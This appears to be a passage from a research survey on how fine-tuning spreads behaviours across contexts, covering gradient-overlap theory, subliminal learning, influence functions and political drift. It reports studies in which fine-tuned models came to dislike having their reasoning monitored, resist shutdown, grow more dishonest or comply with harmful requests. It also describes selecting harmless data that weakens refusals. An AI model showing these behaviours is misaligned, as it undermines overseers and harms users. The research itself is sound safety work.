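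In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on text in which the model claims to be conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a wish for lasting memory and autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these views was explicit in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The changes were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

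The consciousness result could instead have arisen because training on claims of feeling makes a model agree to any statement about its inner life. Hunter and colleagues found that training on claims of sentience often raised power-seeking, which counts somewhat against this explanation because they scored each trait with its own questions. But their experiment used different data and models, so it does not replicate the consciousness result.

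Researchers published these cases because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for more such cases, described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. It produced 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but caused one of eight behaviours unrelated to their content, such as resisting shutdown. Each dataset contained about 150 examples, and many of those tuned on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same effect in other model families.

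For a dataset to be included, the behaviour only had to rise above the margin of error around its original rate and appear in at least three test answers. The search also kept only the successes, so the collection shows that such datasets are easy to make, but not how common they are among the datasets developers use. At least one developer has trained a model on such a dataset. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset of business skills, which Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

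Hunter and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of the ordinary case, because they did not select traits for their side effects. Across 237 successful attempts to change a trait, by training or by prompting, other traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the target. Some side effects were unwelcome even when the target was benign. For instance, training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations across three models. Part of this increase may be drift, which also raised compliance in one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, when training targeted other traits.

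### Political and ideological leanings

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and passed automated moderation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, then had a language model judge the political lean of each fine-tuned model's answers on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays.

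Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's answers on other political subjects right by an average of 0.19 on the judge's scale, and training on left-leaning economics moved them left by 0.17. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Drift can't explain this, because the questions were identical and the two models moved in opposite directions. The effect also appeared with data that a company might use. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model left by 0.15.

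Some answers to questions with no political content also shifted. The right-trained models more often chose to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise, and the left-trained models more often chose the opposite. Neither group changed its choices between east and west. This suggests that part of the effect came from a loose association with the words "left" and "right", in addition to any coherent ideology.

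In one test, training a model on answers about musical taste changed its political answers more than training on economics did, although economics is much closer to politics. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 chatty answers from the point of view of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.65, compared with 0.28 for the model trained on right-leaning economics. The music answers conveyed a whole character, whereas the economics answers had little personality. When the researchers rewrote either set in the usual ChatGPT tone, the shifts became smaller.

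An experiment on food safety isolated the effect of tone. One dataset contained accurate answers in a plain style, a second had the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, and a third contained pseudoscientific answers. The table shows how much more credulous or wellness-like the judge found the model's answers on other subjects than the original model's answers.

| Test subject | Accurate, plain | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscientific |
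|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Architecture | −0.18 | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| Weather | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| Control questions | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The wellness tone carried over to architecture slightly more than to health, which is the closer subject. Part of the score probably reflects style alone, because scores rose by 0.27 even on the control questions. But the tone also affected how the model responded to users who described dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, compared with 0.58 after training on accurate answers in the wellness tone and 0.10 after training on pseudoscience.

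The political shifts were smaller in other settings. In Gemma-3 12B, an open model, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On OpinionsQA, a set of survey questions that requires no judge, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found no left-right political division between two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained to name different favourite sports teams. One copy learned from 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and the other from 99 examples with teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, and he tested this with nine questions answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

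Both models changed, but in much the same way. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model had almost always chosen 9. They became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion, so neither had a clear partisan tilt. When Terry asked for explanations, the models often contradicted themselves or produced nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

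The southern and coastal models serve as controls for each other. They changed alike, so the choice of team explains little of the change, most of which looks like drift. Terry suggests that both models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or that they had become less coherent. Training on sports preferences did shift political beliefs, as Graham and colleagues say when they cite his experiment, but the result doesn't show that the politics of the teams' regions carried over. A team's name may be too weak a clue about the person who likes it, although the two studies also used different models and question formats.

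### Facts and documents

The reversal curse shows that training may not spread even when the subject matter is almost identical. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 rewordings of each fact, all with the description before the name. The largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

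For facts that the model had learned with the name first, the researchers also checked whether a question containing the description made the correct name any likelier than a random name from the training data. It did not, so training on the forward fact had produced no detectable spillover, not even a rise in probability too small to change the answer. Yet models can easily make the same inference when the sentence is in the prompt, which shows that reasoning from a statement in a prompt is different from learning its consequences through training.

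The reversal curse does not hold for every language model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved models' performance on reversal tasks by training them on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on both orders answered almost equally well in either direction. The paper attributes the failure to a bias towards the word order seen in training and finds that the models did understand inverse relations.

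These remedies may work by teaching the reverse fact separately rather than by making the forward fact spread. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model recalls the reverse only if its training explicitly required it to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Their measurements of the model's internal representations were consistent with it storing the fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

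Models also failed to learn negations in work by Mayne and colleagues (2026), which Hunter and colleagues cite as another surprising failure to pick up true beliefs that follow from the training text. A sentence that denies a claim shares nearly all its words with one that asserts it, so similarity of wording would be a particularly bad guide to what the model comes to believe.

The reversal curse shows that closely related contexts can remain separate when the model was never trained to produce the output that the second context requires. It doesn't show that a trait such as flattery will stay in the context where a developer trained it, because flattery can appear in the answer to almost any question, whereas a fact such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies" is relevant to very few.

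The form of the training text can also affect whether traits spread. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected human-written web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did, even across models. Only the question-and-answer format trained the model to respond to a user in keeping with these themes. The synthetic questions and answers may also have been more uniform than the web documents, which could have contributed to the difference.

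*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a similar difference between conversations and documents. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers to political questions and their results on a separate task that measured gender bias. Models trained on documents about factory farming, the gig economy or medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on those subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. The conversations and documents covered different subjects, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Vetter and colleagues.

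### What topic can and cannot explain

Topic has some influence on how far behaviour spreads. The political shifts in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* became weaker as the questions moved further in meaning from the training material. Graham and colleagues also found larger shifts on ideological subjects than on everyday ones. A forecaster who knew only the topics could therefore do better than chance in some experiments. But the distance between two topics cannot be used to predict which behaviour will spread, and it is the same whichever of the two the model is trained on.

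In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject and tested them in others. Sycophancy was about as common in the other subjects as in the trained one. Unsafe advice generally spread less, even though both experiments included medical training and tests on sports. This suggests that spread depends on the behaviour as well as on how different the subjects are, although the datasets came from different sources.

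To compare rates, Mukherjee and colleagues convert each into a position on the normal curve, so that 2.3% becomes −2 and 50% becomes 0. On this scale, the rates in the trained subject and in another subject lie close to a straight line across models and training settings:

position in the other subject ≈ *α* + *β* × position in the trained subject

The slope, *β*, measures how quickly the behaviour rises in another context as the model learns it in the trained one. For unsafe advice in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports but 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. Suppose both rates start at 2.3% and training raises the rate in the trained subject to 50%. The first slope would give about 36% unsafe answers in sports, and the second would give about 5% in medicine.

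OLMo is the extreme case, because the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 from sports to medicine. A symmetric measure of topic similarity would still have given the same forecast for both of OLMo's results, because medicine and extreme sports are equally similar whichever one the developer trains on.

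## Shared gradients as the first-order cause of spillover

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can calculate in advance how a small gradient step will change the probabilities of other answers in other contexts. The calculation also suggests why unsafe advice might spread more readily from medicine to extreme sports than the other way round.

### The first-order rule

Let *g* be the gradient of log p(*y* | *c*), where *y* is the trained answer and *c* is its context. Let *g*′ be the gradient of log p(*y*′ | *c*′), for any other answer in any other context. A training step moves each parameter by *η* times its entry in *g*. The effect on log p(*y*′ | *c*′) is roughly the distance the parameter moved times its entry in *g*′. Adding this up over all parameters gives

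change in log p(*y*′ | *c*′) ≈ *η* × (*g*₁*g*′₁ + *g*₂*g*′₂ + …) = *η* × ⟨*g*, *g*′⟩

The sum ⟨*g*, *g*′⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. Training on the first answer makes the second more likely if this sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. The rule is "first-order" because it treats each parameter's sensitivity as constant during the step. Halving the step size halves the effect and reduces the error from this approximation to about a quarter.

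Suppose a model has three parameters, the log-probabilities of two answers have gradients *g* = (2, 1, 0) and *g*′ = (1, 0, 3), and the step size is *η* = 0.01. The inner product of the gradients is 2, so a step on the first answer raises the log-probability of the second by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The same step raises the log-probability of the first by 0.01 × (4 + 1) = 0.05, so the second changes by 40% as much. A step on the second answer raises its own log-probability by 0.01 × (1 + 9) = 0.10 and that of the first by 0.02, which is 20% as much.

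The inner product is the same in both directions, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry theorem for one-step changes of this kind. The share that spreads is different because it also depends on the trained gradient's own length:

share = ⟨*g*, *g*′⟩ / ⟨*g*, *g*⟩

OLMo's slopes for unsafe advice are 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports and 0.16 in reverse. If these slopes were shares in this sense, the sports gradient's squared length would be about five times the medicine gradient's, and the cosine between the two gradients would be about 0.36. This is speculative, because the slopes come from rates of unsafe answers over whole training runs, not from gradients. But it shows that gradient similarity is compatible with lopsided spillover.

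Many different answers can show a behaviour such as flattery, so the gradient for the behaviour is the average of those answers' gradients, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. Estimating this average requires examples, which can be hard to collect from the original model when the behaviour is rare. If it appears in 0.05% of answers, a researcher must sample about 2,000 to find one.

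### A toy model with one shared feature

The goblin example used a number shared by all contexts and a separate number for each context. We can make the shared part stronger or weaker by giving it a size, *s*:

log-odds of the behaviour in context *c* = −4 + *s* × *w* + *v*(*c*)

Training adjusts *w*, which all contexts share, and *v*(*c*), which is specific to context *c*. Both start at zero, so in every context the behaviour begins with log-odds of −4, a probability of 1.8%.

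In the trained context, the log-odds have a sensitivity of *s* to *w* and 1 to that context's own *v*. In another context, they have the same sensitivity to *w* but none to the trained context's *v*. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore *s*², and that of the trained gradient with itself is *s*² + 1. The other context receives

share = *s*² / (*s*² + 1)

of the trained change in log-odds. The sensitivities never change in this model, so the share is the same after one step as after a thousand.

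Suppose that, for both *s* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, training raises the log-odds in the trained context from −4 to +4, which takes the behaviour from 1.8% to 98.2%. If *s* = 1, the log-odds in the other context rise by half of that 8-point increase, to 0, and the behaviour there reaches 50%. If *s* = 0.2, they rise by only 0.04 / 1.04, or 3.8%, of the increase, and the behaviour there reaches about 2.4%.

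Under this model, a developer who wants spillover should get more of it by training the behaviour in several contexts at once. With *n* contexts, every example raises *w*, but each *v* rises only with examples from its own context, so the share that reaches an untrained context becomes *ns*² / (*ns*² + 1). When *s* = 0.2, training in 25 contexts instead of one raises the share from 3.8% to 50%.

### The rule inside a language model

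A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each position. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, therefore split the first-order change into three factors. For a single predicted token, the formula is

change in log-probabilities at *x*′ ≈ −*η* × *A*(*x*′) × *K*(*x*′, *x*) × *G*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the training input, *y* the token it should produce and *x*′ the input on which we observe the change. It is easiest to read from right to left. *G* is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, the entry for that token is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, and the minus sign in front of the formula turns this into an upward push. *K* contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits in the two contexts (here, logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities).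 *A* adjusts the result so that the probabilities at *x*′ still add up to 1.

In the toy model, the size of the gap falls from 0.982 to 0.018 during training, so the last steps change both contexts very little. *K* stays at *s*² throughout.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one exaggerated training step on an image of a 4, the classifier gave more probability to the label "4" when shown a 9, which it treats as similar to a 4. Its prediction for a 0 barely changed.

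The calculation is more complicated for answers with many tokens, because each token's context includes the tokens before it. The full formula adds up the influence of every token in the training answer on every token in the observed answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests and avoids this complication by considering only the first token.

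Ren tested the full version on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the log-probabilities of alternative answers to 500 of those prompts. Rewordings of the trained answer became more likely at first and then less likely, while ungrammatical answers, such as the trained answer with its words shuffled, became less likely throughout.

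Ren explains this as two opposing effects. Training on one answer makes similar answers more likely through *K*, but the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to 1, so making the trained answer more likely also pushes the others down. As the model learns the trained answer, *G* shrinks and the upward effect on the rewordings becomes too weak to offset the downward one. A forecast from gradients at the start of training would therefore get the direction of change right early on and wrong later. But these measurements concern exact wordings, and a behaviour can keep spreading while one way of expressing it becomes less likely.

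### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use the same gradients in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* to prove that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their theorem is about a model fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples until its outputs match new targets. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a separate set of evaluation inputs.

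The theorem relies on two geometric ideas. The tangent space of the training examples contains every parameter change that we can make by adding their gradients together in any proportions. One example gives a line and two usually give a plane. The overlap, *γ*, measures how much movement within this space affects the evaluation inputs. For each direction *v* of length 1 in the tangent space, we calculate the average squared change in the evaluation outputs per unit of movement, and *γ*² is the smallest of these values:

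*γ*² = minimum over *v* of the average of |*J*ₓ*v*|²

where *J*ₓ is the table of sensitivities of the outputs on input *x* to the parameters. The theorem then gives

spillover ≥ constant × (*γ* × *r* / *σ*)²

Here *r* is the initial gap between the outputs on the training examples and their targets, and *σ* is the largest change in those outputs that a unit of movement can cause.

The proof has four steps:

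1. To close the gap *r*, the parameters must move at least about *r* / *σ*. The proof allows a factor of two because the sensitivities may change slightly along the way.
2. Gradient descent only ever adds up gradients of the training examples, so nearly all of this movement lies in the tangent space. The part outside it grows with the square of *r* and is negligible when the gap is small.
3. Every unit of movement in the tangent space changes the evaluation outputs by at least *γ* on average, in the root-mean-square sense, so the total change is at least about *γ* × *r* / *σ*.
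4. The outputs also change in ways that the linear approximation misses, but for a small enough gap these are too small to cancel the effect.

The toy model satisfies the bound exactly, apart from the constant. If we take the log-odds as the output and train on one example, then *r* = 8, *σ* = √(*s*² + 1) and *γ* = *s*² / √(*s*² + 1). This makes *γ* × *r* / *σ* equal to 8 × *s*² / (*s*² + 1), which is the rise in log-odds that we calculated for the other context.

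The share of a trained change that spills into another context depends on the direction in which the parameters move, not on how far they move. In the toy model, when the shared and separate features are equal in size, the other context receives half of the change. If we made every feature ten times as large, training would need only a tenth of the movement to reach its target, but the other context would still receive half. A lower learning rate reaches the same endpoint in more steps, and stopping early reduces the trained change and the spillover together.

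Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data from two populations, A and B. They pretrained small models on 5,000 examples from both, fine-tuned them on between 8 and 100 relabelled examples from A, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. In one experiment, each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two had in common. With 32 examples, the average squared change on B was:

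| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| One attention layer with a small network | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The calculated overlap and the similarity of the inputs both rose with the number of shared directions, so this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations.

The second experiment increased the variance of B while keeping its mean fixed. Points in B moved further from those in A, but spillover grew, so distance in input space doesn't prevent spillover by itself. However, the larger inputs would magnify any change in a linear model's parameters, so the result is weak evidence about contexts that are distant because they concern a different subject. In a further test, a penalty on parameter movement greatly reduced the movement but left substantial spillover when the overlap was high.

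Several conditions of the theorem don't hold for ordinary language-model fine-tuning. The proof assumes squared error, which has a finite target, while language models learn by raising the log-probability of the example text. It also assumes few examples, because *γ* depends on the direction that affects the evaluation inputs least. Each new example adds directions, so *γ* can't rise and may fall. If one direction has no effect on the evaluation inputs, *γ* is zero and the bound no longer guarantees any spillover, although movement in the other directions may still cause a lot of it.

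For a language model, even 50 examples may be too many. If each answer has 100 tokens, the vocabulary has 150,000 entries and every logit counts as an output, the tangent space would need 750 million independent directions, far more than a typical small adapter has trainable values. Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but they tested only linear and simple non-linear models, and they say that real language models need more detailed study. A low *γ* also would not show that a fine-tune is safe, because the theorem sets a minimum for spillover but no maximum.

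### Subliminal learning

Gradients can overlap even when two texts have nothing recognisable in common. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the results. The student often shows the teacher's preference when asked about subjects related to the trait. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model.

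Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, if a student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher (as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

The first-order reasoning is short. Let *Δ* be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*ₓ*Δ*. If the student takes a step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by *η* × *J*ₓᵀ*J*ₓ*Δ*, where *J*ₓᵀ is the table *J*ₓ with rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this movement with *Δ* is

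*η* × |*J*ₓ*Δ*|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. The derivation places no condition on *x*, which could be a question about cats, a number sequence or random noise. If *Δ* was itself a gradient step towards loving cats, the first-order rule implies that imitating the teacher on any of these inputs makes the student more likely to love cats, or at worst has no effect.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by *Δ* = (0.1, 0.1), and the output on some input has sensitivities of (1, 2) to them. The teacher's output is then 0.3 higher than the student's, so training moves the student by *η* × (0.3, 0.6). The inner product of this movement with *Δ* is 0.09*η*, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait of loving cats. In a different student, loving cats might correspond to (0.1, −0.1). The inner product of the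 same movement with that direction is −0.03*η*, so this student moves away from the trait. The theorem requires a shared starting point because its guarantee depends on the parameters having the same role in both models.

The theorem covers a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests many steps, using a classifier of handwritten digits with extra outputs that stand for no digit. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora found that the gradient for matching the extra outputs stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the gradient for recognising digits throughout training, and that this alignment helped to cause the student's ability to recognise digits. A method meant to prevent the transfer weakened the alignment but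 did not stop the transfer. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a version of this setup with three extra outputs, in which the student sees only random noise and never receives training on its digit outputs.

A teacher with a cat-loving system prompt has no parameter change *Δ*, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to connect the two cases. Its experiments indicate that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations) and that fine-tuning teaches the student a closely aligned vector. Adding the teacher's vector to the untrained model largely reproduced the effect, and removing the vector from the teacher while keeping the system prompt largely prevented it.

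Researchers disagree about whether a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student must connect a slight shift in the numbers to the same preference that produced it. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between base models with different initial weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. The theorem shows only that a shared start is sufficient under its conditions, so it is consistent with this result but does not explain it. The transfer may occur because models trained on similar kinds of text come to express preferences in similar ways.

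The theorem predicts the direction of the change but not whether it will be large enough to notice, and in practice some traits transfer while others don't. The signal may also depend on very little of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. When they excluded those tokens from training, the transfer mostly disappeared. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student often also becomes more likely to show traits related to the one the researchers gave the teacher, so testing only for the original trait can miss part of the spillover.

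### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Gradients measured before training could predict the results of a whole run if the model's sensitivities stayed constant throughout. The model would then behave like its linearised version:

linearised output = original output + *J*ₓ × (new parameters − original parameters)

Some evidence supports this approximation. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites work by Malladi and colleagues in which a method that used only the pretrained model's gradients performed about as well on language tasks as fine-tuning. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same work includes cases where fine-tuning was not linear.

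Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore encourage linearity by penalising the squared distance from the original parameters. They prove a limit on how far the penalised model's outputs can differ from those of its linearised version, assuming squared error and plain gradient descent. They then train LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The divergence in the table compares the predicted probabilities of the real and linearised models, and is zero when they match.

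| Task | Penalty | Parameter movement | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 0.106 | 74.6% |
| CoLA | 1 | 0.615 | 0.179 | 80.2% |
| CoLA | None | 0.960 | 0.210 | 79.7% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| SST-2 | None | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

The strongest penalty brought both models closer to their linearised versions but reduced accuracy. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 cut the movement by about 80% without reducing the divergence. Two models have a divergence of 0.54, in natural-log units, if one gives a label a 95% probability and the other gives it about 48%. The linearised model could therefore be a poor guide to individual predictions.

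This is weak support for linearity in the cases that matter for spillover. Developers usually fine-tune without such a penalty, and chat models are much larger than RoBERTa-base. The comparison also used inputs from the task the model was learning, and a model could be close to linear on those inputs but not in other contexts, or the reverse.

Some forecasts may need only the weaker assumption that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the inner products between gradients change in overall size during language-model fine-tuning but keep a stable directional structure. In Ren's digit classifier, too, the strength of the influence between classes changed a great deal while its ranking stayed fairly stable. If this holds for behaviours, gradients measured before training could be used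 to predict which contexts will change most, even if the predicted amounts are wrong.

### Where the rule should fail

The approximation should become less accurate the longer training continues, because each step slightly changes the parameters and therefore the gradients. The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, also matters. Many developers use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. As a result, parameters with small but consistent gradients move about as far as those with large ones.

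In the toy model with *s* = 0.2, the gradient for the shared number *w* is a fifth of the gradient for the trained context's own number. Plain gradient descent therefore moves *w* a fifth as far, but Adam would move both numbers by about the same amount. With Adam, the share of the change that reaches the other context would be *s* / (*s* + 1), or 17% instead of 3.8%, and the behaviour there would end at 6.5% instead of 2.4%.

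This might help explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that plain gradient descent failed to teach the student the teacher's vector, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam made transfer easier. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that base models didn't need adaptive optimizers. The results may differ because of the models or training settings, so it is unclear how much the optimizer matters.

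Changes in the features themselves could cause much larger errors. Suppose training can also adjust *s*. As *w* rises, the log-odds become more sensitive to *s*, so *s* grows, which makes them more sensitive to *w*. If *s* starts at 0.2, the share is still 3.8% at the first step. But by the time the trained context has gained 8 points of log-odds, the other context has gained 4.9, and the probability of the behaviour there has reached 71%. A LoRA adapter also multiplies two sets of trained numbers, one of which normally starts at zero, so this kind of growth is possible in real fine-tuning, though the toy model can't show how often it happens.

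The table gives the final rate of the behaviour in the other context when training always takes the trained context from 1.8% to 98.2%.

| Training | *s* starts at 0.2 | *s* starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, *s* fixed | 2.4% | 50% |
| Adam, *s* fixed | 6.5% | 50% |
| Plain gradient descent, *s* trained | 71% | 92% |

In every row, the context with the larger initial overlap ends with more of the behaviour, so predictions based on the initial gradients would rank the two contexts correctly. But they would underestimate the final rate by a factor of almost 30 in the worst case.

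Even a correct ranking may not be enough to predict an outcome that varies between repeat runs, as it did for three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code. A new random seed can change the order of the examples and an adapter's starting values, both of which affect individual gradients. But the full model's average gradient on the training data is the same whatever the seed, so when two runs had different outcomes, a forecast based on that gradient would have been wrong for one of them.

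## Tracing spillover to individual training examples

A researcher can use the first-order rule to rank every example in a dataset by how much it should raise the probability of some unwanted answer. This is a simple form of training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a later output. A good ranking would let developers remove the few examples that cause most of the spillover.

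To rank the training examples, a researcher needs a model to compute gradients and a set of target answers whose probability they want to explain. If both come from a model that has already become misaligned, the ranking explains spillover after the fact. To forecast spillover, the researcher must compute the gradients on the original model and use target answers that exist before the training run, such as harmful answers from an older dataset.

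### Influence functions

The first-order rule estimates the effect of one training step. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how the end result of training would change if one example counted slightly more. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. It starts from parameters that minimise the average loss (the negative log-probability of the training answers) and gives one example a small extra weight *ε*.

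1. At the minimum, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. The extra weight adds a new push of *ε* × *g*, where *g* is the gradient of the example's log-probability.
2. The parameters move by a small amount *δ* until the rest of the data balances this push. The opposing push is *H* × *δ*, where *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum.
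3. Setting *Hδ* = *εg* gives *δ* = *ε* × *H*⁻¹*g*.
4. The log-probability of a target answer with gradient *g*′ therefore changes by about *ε* × ⟨*g*′, *H*⁻¹*g*⟩.

The influence of the example on the target is

influence = ⟨*g*′, *H*⁻¹*g*⟩

and removing the example from a dataset of *n* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*.

Without *H*⁻¹, the influence would be the plain inner product of the first-order rule. *H*⁻¹ shrinks movement in directions of high curvature, where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Suppose the curvature is 10 for one parameter and 1 for another, and the target's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Their inner products with the target's gradient are 3 and 1, but their influences are 0.3 and 1. One training step on A would affect the target more than one step on B, but by the end of training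 the other examples would have cancelled most of A's effect.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, neither of which holds for a language model. *H* is also far too large to calculate. Even for an adapter with only 131,072 trainable numbers, it would have about 17 billion entries. Researchers often approximate *H* with EK-FAC, which builds it from much smaller matrices. Others replace *H* with the identity matrix, which brings back the plain inner product. Many also divide by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine.

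### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Research on refusals provides some of the best evidence that such scores can forecast spillover. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests whose responses were rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers warned that attackers could search for the harmless data that does the most damage.

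He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried to pick out such data before training. They calculated the gradient *g* of each harmless example in the original Llama-2-7b-Chat. They also averaged the gradients of harmful answers to ten requests about illegal activities (*g*_harm) and of safe answers to the same requests (*g*_safe). They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which often show whether the model is refusing, and scaled the gradients because the method otherwise favoured short answers. Each example then received the score

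score = ⟨*g*, *g*_harm⟩ − ⟨*g*, *g*_safe⟩

This is a forecast because it uses the original model and answers from an existing dataset. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the 100 examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 100 with the lowest, then tested each version on 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often each version fully complied.

| Data and score | Highest 100 | Lowest 100 | Random 100 |
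|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, full score | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Dolly, full score | 53.3% | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% | 8.2% |

On Alpaca, the highest-scoring harmless examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which led to 65.8% compliance.

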